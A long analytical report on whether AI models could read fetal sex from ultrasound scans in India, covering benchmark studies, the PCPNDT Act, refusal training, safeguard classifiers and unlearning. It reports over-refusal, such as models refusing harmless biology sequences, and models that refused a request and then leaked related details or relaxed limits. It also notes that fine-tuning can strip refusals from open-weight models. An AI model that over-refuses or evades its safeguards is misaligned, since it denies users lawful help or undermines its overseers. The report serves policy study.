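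Reuters had more success with eBay, which removed nine listings that offered sex tests for delivery to India after Reuters reported them, and began a review of its controls. Amazon's American website also lists such tests but does not offer to deliver them to India. To stop its own sales to India, a shop only has to recognise the product and the delivery address. It does not have to decide whether a page is an advertisement or what its customers have a right to read.

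There seems to have been no public order by December 2026 against an app or AI chatbot for helping people learn the sex of a fetus. The government can act against apps, however. In April 2025 it had Google remove one from its app store for showing India's borders incorrectly (IANS, *Govt directs Google to remove Chinese app for showing wrong map*). The government used the law, interpreted by the Court in *Shreya Singhal*, that lets officials demand the removal of illegal material.

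It is less clear how Section 22 would apply to a chatbot. Under the companies' reading, a chatbot's answer would be an advertisement only if it promoted a product or service, but under the government's reading other answers could count too. The Act's separate ban on communicating the sex of a fetus might also apply. A chatbot's developer would also find it harder to rely on *Shreya Singhal*, because that ruling protects companies that carry other people's material, and a chatbot composes its own answers.

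## Software learns to read fetal scans, 2021–2026

Search engines could help couples find someone willing to read a scan, but they could not read one. By 2021, software was getting close. Borundiya and colleagues had built a program to mask a fetus's sex, which first had to find the part of the image that revealed it. In *PFP-LHCINCA* (2022), Kaplan, Ekinci and colleagues trained a program to identify the sex.

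Earlier attempts had used 100 images or fewer and reached accuracies between 63 and 94 percent. Kaplan and colleagues used one image from each of 671 pregnancies at a hospital in Turkey and checked the answers against birth certificates. Their best version got 665 right (99.11 percent) and ran on an ordinary laptop.

That figure is probably higher than the program would achieve in everyday use. A radiologist with five years' experience of fetal scans took every image for this purpose, and an obstetrician checked it, so the program was never given a poor image. Kaplan and colleagues tested the program by repeatedly training it on nine tenths of the images and classifying the rest. But they had already used all 671 images to choose the features it would use, so the test images had already influenced its design.

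Frisch, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to Determine Fetal Sex*, used far more material, 19,212 image slices from a practice that determines fetal sex for large numbers of patients. They trained a model on 11,769 slices and tested it on the other 7,443. It correctly sorted 88.27 percent of the test slices into four categories: male, female, impossible to assess, and images with added text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.90 for each sex and 0.98 for added text. Detecting text does not depend on fetal anatomy, so this category probably raised the overall accuracy.

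To see what 88.27 percent would mean for parents, suppose that a program always answers "boy" or "girl" and is equally accurate for both. Among 1,000 pregnancies at the natural sex ratio, there are about 512 boys and 488 girls. The program would call 431 of the girls "girl" (488 × 0.8827), and also 60 of the boys (512 × 0.1173). The share of "girl" verdicts that are wrong is then

60 ÷ (60 + 431) ≈ 12 percent,

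or about one in eight. At the accuracy that Kaplan and colleagues report, it would be about one in 107. A couple who want a son and act on a wrong verdict would end a pregnancy with a boy. That risk might put some couples off, but families in India already pay for home remedies and faked scans that reveal nothing at all.

Frisch and colleagues measured accuracy per image, while parents want one answer per pregnancy. A scan produces many images, so a reader can ignore the unclear ones, which should make the overall answer more reliable. But errors on images of the same fetus tend to occur together. If the fetus is lying awkwardly, fifty images may be no more useful than one. Accuracy per image can also be overstated if images from one pregnancy are in both the training set and the test set, because the model is then tested on images nearly identical to those it was trained on. Even experts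 can't determine the sex from every scan. In an older study that Borundiya and colleagues cite, doctors could do so in 441 of 496 patients.

By 2026 the French company Sonio was testing a program that checks whether a routine fetal scan is complete. *Performance of AI for Automatic Detection and Localization of Fetal Ultrasound Views* (Morisset, Amabile and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program looks for 61 standard views and 76 anatomical structures, and also detects the position of the placenta and the sex of the fetus. The 34,001 test images came from 69 centres in the United States, Europe and Africa. A country with a ban on fetal sex determination could simply prohibit a program that only identifies sex, but prohibiting this one would also mean losing a check that could help doctors notice a missing view of the heart.

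### General-purpose models

Sonio's developers chose to include fetal sex, but only testing can show how a general-purpose model reads a fetal scan. In December 2025, *Fetal-Gauge* (Alasmawi, Saeed and Yaqub, 2025) tested 15 vision-language models on 93,451 multiple-choice questions about 42,036 images from 13 public datasets. The questions cover which view an image shows, whether it meets the clinical standard for that view, how the fetus is lying, whether a head looks normal, and what structure is inside a red box. None of them is about the sex of the fetus.

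Guessing would get 26 percent of the answers right. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 55 percent, and Lingshu, a medical model trained partly on adult ultrasound, got 46 percent. Most of the other models scored close to chance. GPT-5 named the view correctly 66 percent of the time but did no better than chance at identifying how the fetus was lying. It recognised 85 percent of large structures and 48 percent of small ones. The score for small structures is perhaps the most relevant to fetal sex, which shows in only a small part of the image.

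Fine-tuning changed the results much more than the choice of model. Llama 3.2, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 33 percent as released. After Alasmawi and colleagues fine-tuned it on the benchmark's training images, it scored 85 percent, 30 points above GPT-5. Qwen2.5-VL, a smaller open-weight model from Alibaba, rose from 24 to 52 percent and then got worse with more training. Fine-tuning does not always work well, but it can make a model that read scans badly at release good at reading them, without the developer knowing.

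The gain would probably be smaller on scans from a new clinic, because nearly half of the images show phantoms, the artificial fetuses sonographers practise on, and almost all the phantom images in both the training and test sets come from one dataset. The fine-tuned Llama also remained poor at judging whether a head was normal. It was right 48 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for guessing.

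The result still casts doubt on a reassurance about AI tools that Bharadwaj KSS, the medical AI founder, gave South First: "You cannot extract something that it has not been designed to reveal." That is reasonable for a hosted program with a short, fixed list of outputs, but much less so for an open-weight model, because users can train it themselves to reveal what it was not designed to.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Fetal Ultrasound Interpretation with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tested newer models in May 2026 on 3,205 questions about 1,892 fetal images. These are some of the scores:

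| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 36.7% |
| Best medical model (Hulu-Med) | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.1 with specialist fetal tools | 87.9% |

The general-purpose models could identify what an image showed but were bad at measuring it. Gemini 3 Flash chose the correct view from four options 91 percent of the time, but it chose the correct stomach size only 21 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

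In the last row of the table, GPT-5.1 could call separate programs that identify views, outline organs and estimate fetal age, and then weigh their answers. GPT-5.1 itself was not changed. Hu and colleagues chose the tools to match the tasks in the questions, so a large gain is not surprising, and it would not extend to tasks without a tool. Still, the gain shows that a general-purpose model's score without tools can understate what someone could do with it.

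Two other studies suggest that experience with fetal images matters more than general ability. *Epistemic-aware Vision-Language Foundation Model for Fetal Ultrasound Interpretation* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly small model trained on 1.19 million images from 20,566 patients. The model takes all the images from an examination together and writes a report, so its results are closer to an answer per pregnancy. On a 100-point measure of whether the reports contained the right clinical findings, it scored 31, against 15 for GPT-5 and 18 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three scores are low, but naming the view is much easier. *Benchmarking Ultrasound Foundation Models for Fetal Plane Classification* (Barrientos, Du and Dvornek, 2026) tested publicly available ultrasound models after training only a small final layer on Spanish scans. The best one named the view correctly in 93 percent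 of new Spanish images and 98 percent of African ones.

None of these tests covers fetal sex, and as of December 2026 there seems to be no published test of a general-purpose model that does. *UltraG-Bench* (September 2026), an ultrasound benchmark that includes Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.4, does not appear to cover it either, since its fetal images are of heads.

The indirect evidence suggests that, without modification, the models in these tests would have been unreliable at identifying fetal sex from scans. But Kaplan and colleagues' program learned the task from 671 images and Frisch and colleagues' from about 12,000, so a general-purpose model could probably learn it through fine-tuning. Developers have also released stronger models since these tests, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models could do by the end of 2026. A hosted model might still refuse to answer, even if it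 were capable of the task.

### Scans by beginners

Most research on scanning by beginners uses blind sweeps, in which the operator moves the probe along set lines across the woman's belly without having to interpret the screen. A specialist or a program reads the video afterwards. *No sonographer, no radiologist* (Arroyo, Marini and colleagues, 2022) reports that someone with no ultrasound experience learned the method in eight hours and scanned 58 women at a health centre in Lima, Peru. The software agreed with a specialist every time on whether the fetus was head down, and 77 percent of the time on where the placenta was.

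Google has since tested the approach in Chicago and Nairobi. AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* reports that five beginners scanned 385 women. The software's estimates of the age of the pregnancy were off by 4.2 days on average, compared with 4.5 days for the standard clinical method. Operators with more training had fewer sweeps rejected. The system rejected 7.9 percent in Chicago, where operators got a handout, verbal instructions and a short demonstration, and 1.8 percent in Nairobi, where they got six hours of practice.

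Lanquist (2026), speaking for Google in *Ask a Scientist*, explains that this work is meant to reach women who now get no scan. A study in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa is testing a device that is close to everyday use. According to its protocol, *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system*, midwives train for one day, then follow a video through six sweeps, which take a minute or two. The screen shows the fetus's estimated age.

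*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings*, a review from August 2026, describes a model that estimates gestational age and was trained on more than two million images from Australia, India and the United Kingdom. If Bharadwaj's account is right, Indian regulators would not currently allow such a model in a clinic there.

Blind sweeps work well for dating because software can estimate age from many different frames, but a question that depends on one particular view is harder to answer. Arroyo and colleagues noted that their sweeps did not always include the views needed to measure the head properly. Barrientos (2025), in *Development and Evaluation of an AI-Driven Telemedicine System for Prenatal Healthcare*, used 90 sweeps that nursing students recorded on a phantom with a handheld probe after an hour of training. Only 346 of the 19,407 frames, or 1.8 percent,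 showed one of the five standard views the software was meant to detect. Success at dating is therefore weak evidence that a beginner could get an image that shows the sex.

Some studies of gestational dating don't involve beginners. In Eisenkolb, Wright and colleagues (2026), *Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence*, certified sonographers performed the sweeps, although the sweeps were untargeted.

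Live guidance could help beginners find a particular view. *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* describes a trial in which software guided beginners as they scanned the hearts of 240 patients and recorded automatically when it detected a good view. An expert scanned the same patients. Five cardiologists, who did not know who had made which scan, reached much the same conclusions from both. Of the clips the software recorded automatically, 99.7 percent were good enough for diagnosis, compared with 40.5 percent of those the beginners recorded by hand. These results may not carry over to fetal scans, because a fetus moves around while the patients' hearts stayed in one place.

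Handheld probes also lower the cost. They sell for $700 to $5,000, compared with $50,000 to $200,000 for a hospital machine, according to *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (Gao, Hart and Sullivan, 2026). The October 2026 review *Point-of-care ultrasound in obstetrics and gynecology* finds that their images are good enough for many focused questions, such as how the fetus is lying, but that quality varies with the device, the patient and the operator.

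Software that works on hospital images may do worse on these probes. Gao and colleagues took a program trained to measure the fetal head on images from hospital machines and tested it on images from a $1,350 handheld probe. Its average error rose from 2.3 to 16.1 millimetres, or about 5 percent of the size of the head. About half of that error probably did not come from the program, since it fell to 8.1 millimetres when they compared the program's measurement with a sonographer's measurement of the same handheld image. The study covered only 18 patients, and a sonographer took the scans.

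### Which inputs AI replaces

By December 2026 AI had affected the four inputs to a disclosure, and the abortion that may follow, very unequally:

| Input | What AI changes |
|---|---|
| Machine | Nothing directly; someone still has to obtain one |
| Getting a usable image | Beginners can manage it for some medical questions, but nobody has shown this for sex |
| Reading the image | Purpose-built programs can do it; general-purpose models are untested |
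| Willingness to disclose | A model has no licence to lose, so this depends on its safeguards and on who runs it |
| Abortion | Nothing |

The illegal networks that Mishra and Jain describe could probably use such software more easily than a couple at home, because they already have portable scanners, customers and people who perform abortions. Some of them lack a person who can read the scan, and the need for one is part of the reason licensed doctors have stayed involved. If software read the scans, a network could operate without its only licensed member, leaving the authorities without the person whom the PCPNDT Act is best at punishing.

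A couple without a scanner would have to get the image from an ordinary clinic, so the clinic still has some control. Mohammed Zeeshan Ali, a radiologist, told South First that he and his colleagues make sure no printed image they give patients shows the sex. This precaution matters more if software can interpret images that most parents could not. It is also easier to check than whether a radiologist kept silent about the sex, since a clinic can keep copies of the images it hands out.

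AI does not replace abortion providers, but they are a much weaker point of control because they cannot easily tell why a woman wants an abortion. Stricter checks on reasons would affect every woman seeking an abortion, most of whom have no interest in the sex of the fetus.

### Whom Indian law can reach

No Indian court seems to have decided who is responsible when a model, rather than a doctor, reads the image, so the answer depends on how broadly the Act's existing wording applies.

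The Act is easy to apply when the scan itself is illegal. Anyone who scans a pregnant woman in a van or at home without being a qualified doctor, or who uses an unregistered machine, breaks the Act regardless of what software reads the result. The Act is harder to apply when a registered clinic performs a lawful scan and the family then shows the image to an AI model.

The Act punishes people who seek a test to learn the sex of a fetus. A prosecutor could argue that asking a model to read the image is such a test. The family could reply that the only test was the scan, which a doctor had already performed for a medical reason. The ban on communicating the sex may cover this case more clearly. It applies to anyone who tells the pregnant woman or her relatives, so a husband who learned the sex from a model and told his wife would appear to break it.

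It would be very difficult to prove that a couple had used a model privately to learn the sex of their fetus. Nobody outside the family takes part, and a decoy can only catch someone who sells tests. Under the Supreme Court's August 2026 ruling, an Appropriate Authority would investigate rather than the police, and its officials are used to inspecting clinics, not examining families' phones.

The doctor who supplied the image is easier to hold responsible under the ban. The ban is not limited to words, so it could well cover a doctor who knowingly gives parents a picture that shows the sex. An accidental disclosure would be harder to punish fairly.

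Someone selling an app for determining fetal sex would be the easiest target, because the seller has to advertise, which Section 22 forbids, and the app's purpose would be obvious. Investigators could download the app and submit test images as often as they liked, without needing a pregnant decoy. Indian sellers appear to take the law seriously. In November 2026 a Mumbai company began making AI-assisted 3D-printed models of unborn babies from parents' existing scans, according to Srivastava, in *Mumbai Startup LifePrint 3D Launches FirstEmbrace*. The models show only the face and upper body, and the company said it would comply with the law by not revealing the sex. A seller abroad has less reason to be careful, although India could still ask an app store to remove the app.

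The developer of an open-weight model would be hard to hold responsible. It published a general-purpose model, perhaps years earlier, and neither sees the scan nor tells anyone the sex. Someone who fine-tunes the model to recognise fetal sex and distributes the result is much more like the seller of an app, because the purpose is clear. But that person may be impossible to find if they act anonymously or from another country.

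The provider of a hosted model runs the computers that produce the answer, so a prosecutor could say that the company communicated the sex. The company could reply that its user chose the image and the question, and that no employee knew about either. If a court found the company guilty, its managers could still rely on the Act's defence of ignorance or due care. That defence would give them a reason to make the model decline such requests, at least in India, and to keep evidence that they had tried.

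## Teaching models to refuse, from 2022

The provider of a hosted model can train it to refuse to tell parents the sex of a fetus, and can use a second program to screen requests and answers. Either method should work better than the search engines' lists of forbidden phrases, because a model can respond to the meaning of a question as well as its wording.

Telling parents a fetus's sex is legal in most countries, so a developer has little reason to train a model to refuse to identify it unless a government asks. There seems to be no published figure for how often any model refuses to read fetal sex from a scan. The evidence on refusals comes from other subjects, such as drugs, weapons and hacking.

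### How refusal training works

After its first round of training, a model continues whatever text it receives and will answer a forbidden question as readily as any other. People or another model then write good replies to thousands of requests, including polite refusals of the forbidden ones, and the developer adjusts the first model's weights to make such replies more likely.

Examples can't cover every request, so developers add preference training. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a separate program, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the usual formula,

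chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)),

so an answer that scores two points higher should win about 88 percent of the time. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that score well. If people reliably prefer a refusal to a disclosure, the model learns to refuse. OpenAI used both stages in InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Later that year Anthropic had a model make many of the comparisons, guided by a short list of written principles.

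A model trained this way has to infer the rule from the cases, and it may infer one that is too broad, such as refusing any request that involves a scan. In late 2024 OpenAI described a more direct method, which teaches the model the text of a written policy and trains it to work out which rule applies before it answers. A policy can state a distinction that is hard to convey by example, such as allowing the model to describe the placenta but not the sex of the fetus.

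Since 2025 OpenAI has also trained its models to answer as much of a risky question as they safely can, instead of refusing all of it. This is close to what an Indian doctor does in performing the whole scan but withholding the sex of the fetus. It is easy to get wrong, because a single "he" or "she" in a long answer would reveal the sex. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar failure with questions about illegal drugs, where the model sometimes refused the explicit request and then gave related practical details.

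Training a model to refuse some illegal requests does not reliably make it refuse others. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, took 269 types of offence from Chinese and American court judgments and wrote 5,747 requests for help with them. They tested ten widely used models and had another AI grade the answers. GPT-4o gave unlawful help about 43 percent of the time. They also trained open-weight models further on widely used safety datasets. Training on example answers made the models less safe with several of the datasets, and preference training helped only a little.

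The models were also more likely to help with crimes against society than with crimes against a person or property, and more likely to help with common, less serious offences than with violent ones. Telling parents the sex of a fetus is probably similar to the offences they were more likely to help with, because it involves no violence and no identifiable victim can complain.

### Safeguard classifiers

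A safeguard classifier is a separate model that reads the request, the answer or both, and blocks whatever breaks the rules. A developer can retrain it without changing the main model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes three layers of protection for GPT-6 Astra: the model's own refusals, safeguard classifiers, and a later search for misuse that the first two missed. Some of OpenAI's classifiers examine the model's internal activity while it runs.

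OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) evaluates gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify text using rules supplied by the operator. An Indian company could in principle give one of these models a rule based on the PCPNDT Act without further training.

When Claude Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, most interfaces send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the conversation can continue. This makes sense for hacking, where a weaker model gives weaker help. It would be much less useful for fetal sex determination, because if the older model could read the scan at all, its one-word answer would help the parents as much as the newer model's.

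Checks that run after the answer have a similar problem. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation just after it responds, recording the kind of harm involved and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. It also flagged 1 percent of the conversations that the classifier did not label potentially harmful. The stronger classifier can also be wrong, so these percentages measure agreement between two programs.

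A later check could stop an illegal clinic that submits scans every day, because the provider could close its account after the first few. A couple who ask once would already know the sex, but clinics affect the sex ratio more than any single couple does, so the check would still have some value.

People can evade refusals, although developers can block the techniques they know about. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic's classifier stops one such technique in over 99 percent of cases.

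### How often models refuse

Developers usually report two rates. One is the share of harmful requests for which the model gave no harmful help, and the other is the share of harmless but sensitive requests that it refused, which is over-refusal. These are some of Anthropic's results:

| | No harmful help | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 98.76% | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 99.78% | 0.23% |
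| Claude Sonnet 5, without product instructions (2026) | 96.67% | 0.59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, without product instructions (2026) | 94.67% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, on claude.ai (2026) | 99.53% | 0.34% |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* and the second from *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. Anthropic keeps changing the test, so the lower figures for 2026 do not necessarily mean the models got worse. The 2026 version covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, including Hindi, Korean and Mandarin, and the grading is deliberately strict. Anthropic measured Fable 5.1 without its classifiers, so the real product should block more.

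The last two rows are for the same weights. The difference comes from the system prompt, standing instructions that Anthropic adds to every conversation on its own website. The prompt cut harmful answers from about 5.3 percent to 0.5 percent, but also made the model refuse a few more harmless requests.

A developer can improve both rates at once. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also refuses fewer harmless ones. For OpenAI's hardest test requests for hacking help, which are designed to get around the safeguards, the refusal rate rose from 59 to 91.5 percent. But improving one rate often worsens the other. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than the previous version but also refused more legitimate ones.

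Over-refusal rates below 1 percent are reassuring only if the harmless requests in the test resemble the ones people will send. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on screening biological sequences for danger, using 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to examine 57 of the stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences. Its refusal rate on the harmless sequences was more than sixty times its over-refusal rate in the table. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused none of either.

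Refusals also affect some users much more than others. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, but most people never ask about virology. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions it was given by the testing company Vals AI. On another test, made up of long tasks, it refused about 35 percent.

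Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent in August, while still barring work on subjects such as virology and toxicology. So a provider can greatly change its over-refusal rate within two months by deciding how much risk to accept. For scans, a model with a similar average could still be nearly useless to midwives.

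Small error rates also matter more when forbidden questions are rare. Suppose people send a model 100,000 questions about scans, and 1,000 of them are forbidden. If a filter catches 95 percent of the forbidden questions and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the others, it misses 50 forbidden questions (1,000 × 0.05) and blocks 1,980 legitimate ones (99,000 × 0.02). About two thirds of the questions it blocks are legitimate.

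The result depends heavily on how well the filter tells the two kinds of question apart:

| Forbidden questions blocked | Others wrongly blocked | Forbidden questions missed | Legitimate users refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.34% | 50 | 337 |
| 95% | 2% | 50 | 1,980 |
| 71% | 18% | 290 | 17,820 |
| 57% | 37% | 430 | 36,630 |

The last two rows use the rates at which Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 refused sequences in *BioFirewall*. Nobody knows which row is closest to how models would handle scans. The forbidden and lawful questions would often come with the same image, which suggests that separating them would be harder than in a typical test of sensitive topics. But most parents who want to know the sex will ask directly, and that question is easy to recognise.

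### Faces in photographs

The closest precedent for a model withholding one fact it can recognise in an image is from 2023, when OpenAI added vision to GPT-4. The model could recognise some people from photographs, and OpenAI decided it should not identify them. The company's system card for the model describes tests with photographs of public figures and OpenAI employees. After training, the model refused more than 98 percent of requests to identify someone, and its rate of correct identifications fell to zero.

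Asking a model to describe someone's face, like asking it to determine fetal sex, is lawful in some places and legally risky in others. The New York Times reported in July 2023 that OpenAI's concerns included Illinois and Europe, where companies need people's consent to use data about their faces. OpenAI limited face descriptions everywhere. This made the model less useful to blind people who relied on it, through an app called Be My Eyes, to learn what was around them. One of them told the newspaper that the app had stopped describing faces to him.

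Such limits have since become common. In 2024 Anthropic published instructions telling Claude never to identify people from their faces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still treats vision as a separate part of its safety testing. Despite these refusals, people can still identify someone by uploading a photograph to a face search engine such as PimEyes.

The precedent shows that a developer can get a model to withhold a fact it could read from an image in nearly all of the developer's own tests. Fetal sex is harder in one respect, because there are only two possible answers. A model that guesses a stranger's name will almost always be wrong, so the few answers that slip through do little harm, but even a blind guess at fetal sex is right about half the time, and a model that was always wrong would be as informative as one that was always right. Training therefore has to stop the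 model from answering at all, because parents could still act on less accurate answers.

### Whether a model knows the local rules

A model has to know the law to refuse only where the law requires it. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, tested eight models on Chinese rules about human reproduction. They took 168 articles from six sets of rules, mainly on assisted reproduction and sperm banks, and had a model turn them into realistic questions from patients, donors and medical staff. Two specialists in medical ethics reviewed the questions and kept 906 open ones.

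Xu and colleagues counted an answer as risky if it got the facts or the rules wrong, encouraged something illegal or unsafe, or left out a necessary warning. These were the results:

| Model | Risky answers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 3.75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.75% |
| Jingyiqianxun, a Chinese medical model | 6.07% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 12.58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16.00% |
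| Doubao | 17.77% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 17.88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 29.91% |

A model's size seems to have mattered more than its country of origin. Claude, an American model, did better than most of the Chinese models, while the small version of DeepSeek did eight times worse than the large one. This is a concern for a ban because small models are the easiest to run on an ordinary computer.

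An AI graded the answers, with an average accuracy of 88.5 percent across six criteria. It was wrong about one time in ten when judging whether an answer followed the rules. That error rate is more than twice the share of risky answers for the two best models, so the study can't establish which of them is safer. Grading errors are less likely to explain the much larger gap between the best and worst models.

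The questions were also text only, so the study did not test whether a model would read a forbidden fact from an image. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may know the rules better, but that may not lead them to cite the rules to patients. When Xu and colleagues asked directly, the models could recite specific regulations accurately, yet most rarely cited any rule when they answered a patient. GPT-4 Turbo did so in seven of its answers. A model that can recite India's PCPNDT Act may therefore still help an Indian couple learn the sex of their fetus.

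### Refusals that depend on the country

Asking about the sex of a fetus is lawful in South Korea, where the ban ended in 2024, but the same question with the same image may involve a crime in India. India and China together account for about a quarter of the world's births, so a model that refused everyone would mostly refuse people who are allowed to know.

The hypothetical filter refuses more legitimate users if it cannot detect where users are. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 questions ask for the sex and that only 1,000 of those come from countries with a ban. If the filter blocks 95 percent of the 5,000, it refuses 3,800 people who asked lawfully. It also wrongly blocks 2 percent of the other 95,000 questions, or 1,900. The number of legitimate users refused rises from 1,980 to 5,700, and the filter catches no more forbidden questions.

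Models do not seem to adjust well to the country on their own. Wang and colleagues found large differences between countries for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided unlawful help in 82 percent of the Chinese cases and 67 percent of the American ones, while GPT-4o avoided it in 57 percent of both. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that a model that often complied with requests about one country tended to comply with requests about others too. Both findings can hold, because the Chinese and American cases involved different offences, and Gemini may have been reacting to those rather than to the country. Neither study seems to have tested the same question while changing only the user's location, which is the test needed for a national ban.

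The provider can often tell roughly where a user is from the payment details or the network address. It could include the country and a sentence about the local law in the system prompt. Judging by how much a system prompt changed Fable 5.1's answers, this might work quite well, and it would be far cheaper than retraining. But many people use a model through another company's app. That company writes its own instructions and may not tell the provider where its customers are.

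Even an accurate location does not always show which law applies. The YouTuber Irfan got into trouble in India over a test that was legal in Dubai. An Indian couple might ask a model about an Indian scan while on holiday abroad, and a British tourist in Delhi might ask about a scan from London. Language is a worse guide than location, since many Indians would ask in English and many Hindi speakers live in countries without a ban. A government will probably have to accept a rule based on approximate location, under which models wrongly refuse some requests and wrongly answer others.

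### A refusing model and a refusing doctor

When a provider improves a hosted model's refusals, the change reaches every user at once, whereas a state that enforces a ban through doctors has to persuade or frighten thousands of them separately. A mistake in training also reaches every user, and it lasts until the provider notices and fixes it.

A single model behaves less consistently than a careful doctor. When Xu and colleagues asked about the same fact in two questions, several models gave inconsistent answers. Wang and colleagues found that models gave different amounts of unlawful help depending on the age, race or occupation a user mentioned. Anthropic's reviewers saw Fable 5.1 sometimes relax a limit it had already set as a conversation went on, whereas a doctor who has refused a family once will probably remember it when they ask again.

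Nobody can bribe a model the way Shabiya's family bribed a doctor, but its provider may lose customers to a competitor that refuses less. That commercial pressure is much weaker than a cash payment for one answer, because questions about fetal sex must be a tiny part of any large provider's business. A small company that sells an app to expectant parents has more to gain from answering.

Doctors usually have much more information about the situation than a model does. A doctor knows which country the clinic is in, can examine the patient, and can check her records if she gives a medical reason for wanting to know the sex. A model has only what the user provides, and it can't verify that a user who claims to be a radiologist is one.

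Honest explanations can even make models refuse more. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) added unverifiable claims of professional authority to harmless questions and found that four small open-weight models refused more often. The effect was much weaker in German than in French. An October version, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), found that the effect persisted with real legal documents. Courts run such models on their own computers to keep case files confidential. If a hospital did the same with scans, its doctors might find the model less helpful when they explain who they are. The result may not apply to larger models, but the difference between German and French is a reason to test models separately in each of India's many languages.

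The last difference is liability. A model gains nothing by disclosing the sex, so it does not need deterring, but someone needs a reason to train it properly and keep checking its answers. If Indian courts held model providers responsible, one prosecution could affect more answers than all the cases against doctors combined.

A provider would also be easier to check than a clinic, and an official could measure its failure rate more precisely than any regulator has ever measured that of doctors. If a hosted model answered 50 of the official's 1,000 test questions, its true failure rate would be between about 3.6 and 6.4 percent, at least for questions like those in the test.

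All of this depends on users having to go through the provider, which people who run an open-weight model at home do not.

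## Removing the capability from the model, from 2023

A model that refuses to tell parents the sex of a fetus may still be able to recognise it, because refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves the skill in the weights. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune until they stop refusing. A model without the skill could not identify the sex even after that fine-tuning.

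Developers can try to remove a skill from a trained model (unlearning), or leave the relevant material out of its training data (data filtering). More recently, researchers have tried confining a skill to weights that the developer can delete. Most of this work concerns text about biological weapons and hacking. No one seems to have published an attempt to remove a model's ability to determine fetal sex.

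### Unlearning by scrambling

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. They cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need but leave out the most dangerous material, because publishing it would help attackers. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent.

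The paper also introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns a token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. RMU scrambles the activations for hazardous text while trying to leave the activations for other text unchanged.

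It needs a set of texts to forget, such as research papers on dangerous biology, and a set to retain, for which Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles. It also picks a random direction, u, and keeps it fixed. Training then adjusts the weights to make this total as small as possible:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

forget loss = average of ‖new activations − c·u‖² over tokens in the texts to forget

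retain loss = average of ‖new activations − original activations‖² over tokens in the texts to retain

The double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers. The forget loss is lowest when every hazardous token produces the same meaningless activations, c·u. Li and colleagues found that a large c, which makes these activations large, makes them hard for later layers to process. The retain loss is lowest when ordinary text produces the same activations as before, and α sets the weight of this loss in the total. Li and colleagues calculated both losses at one layer and changed only that layer and the two before it, which saved memory.

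These were the scores before and after RMU, with general knowledge measured by a broad exam called MMLU:

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

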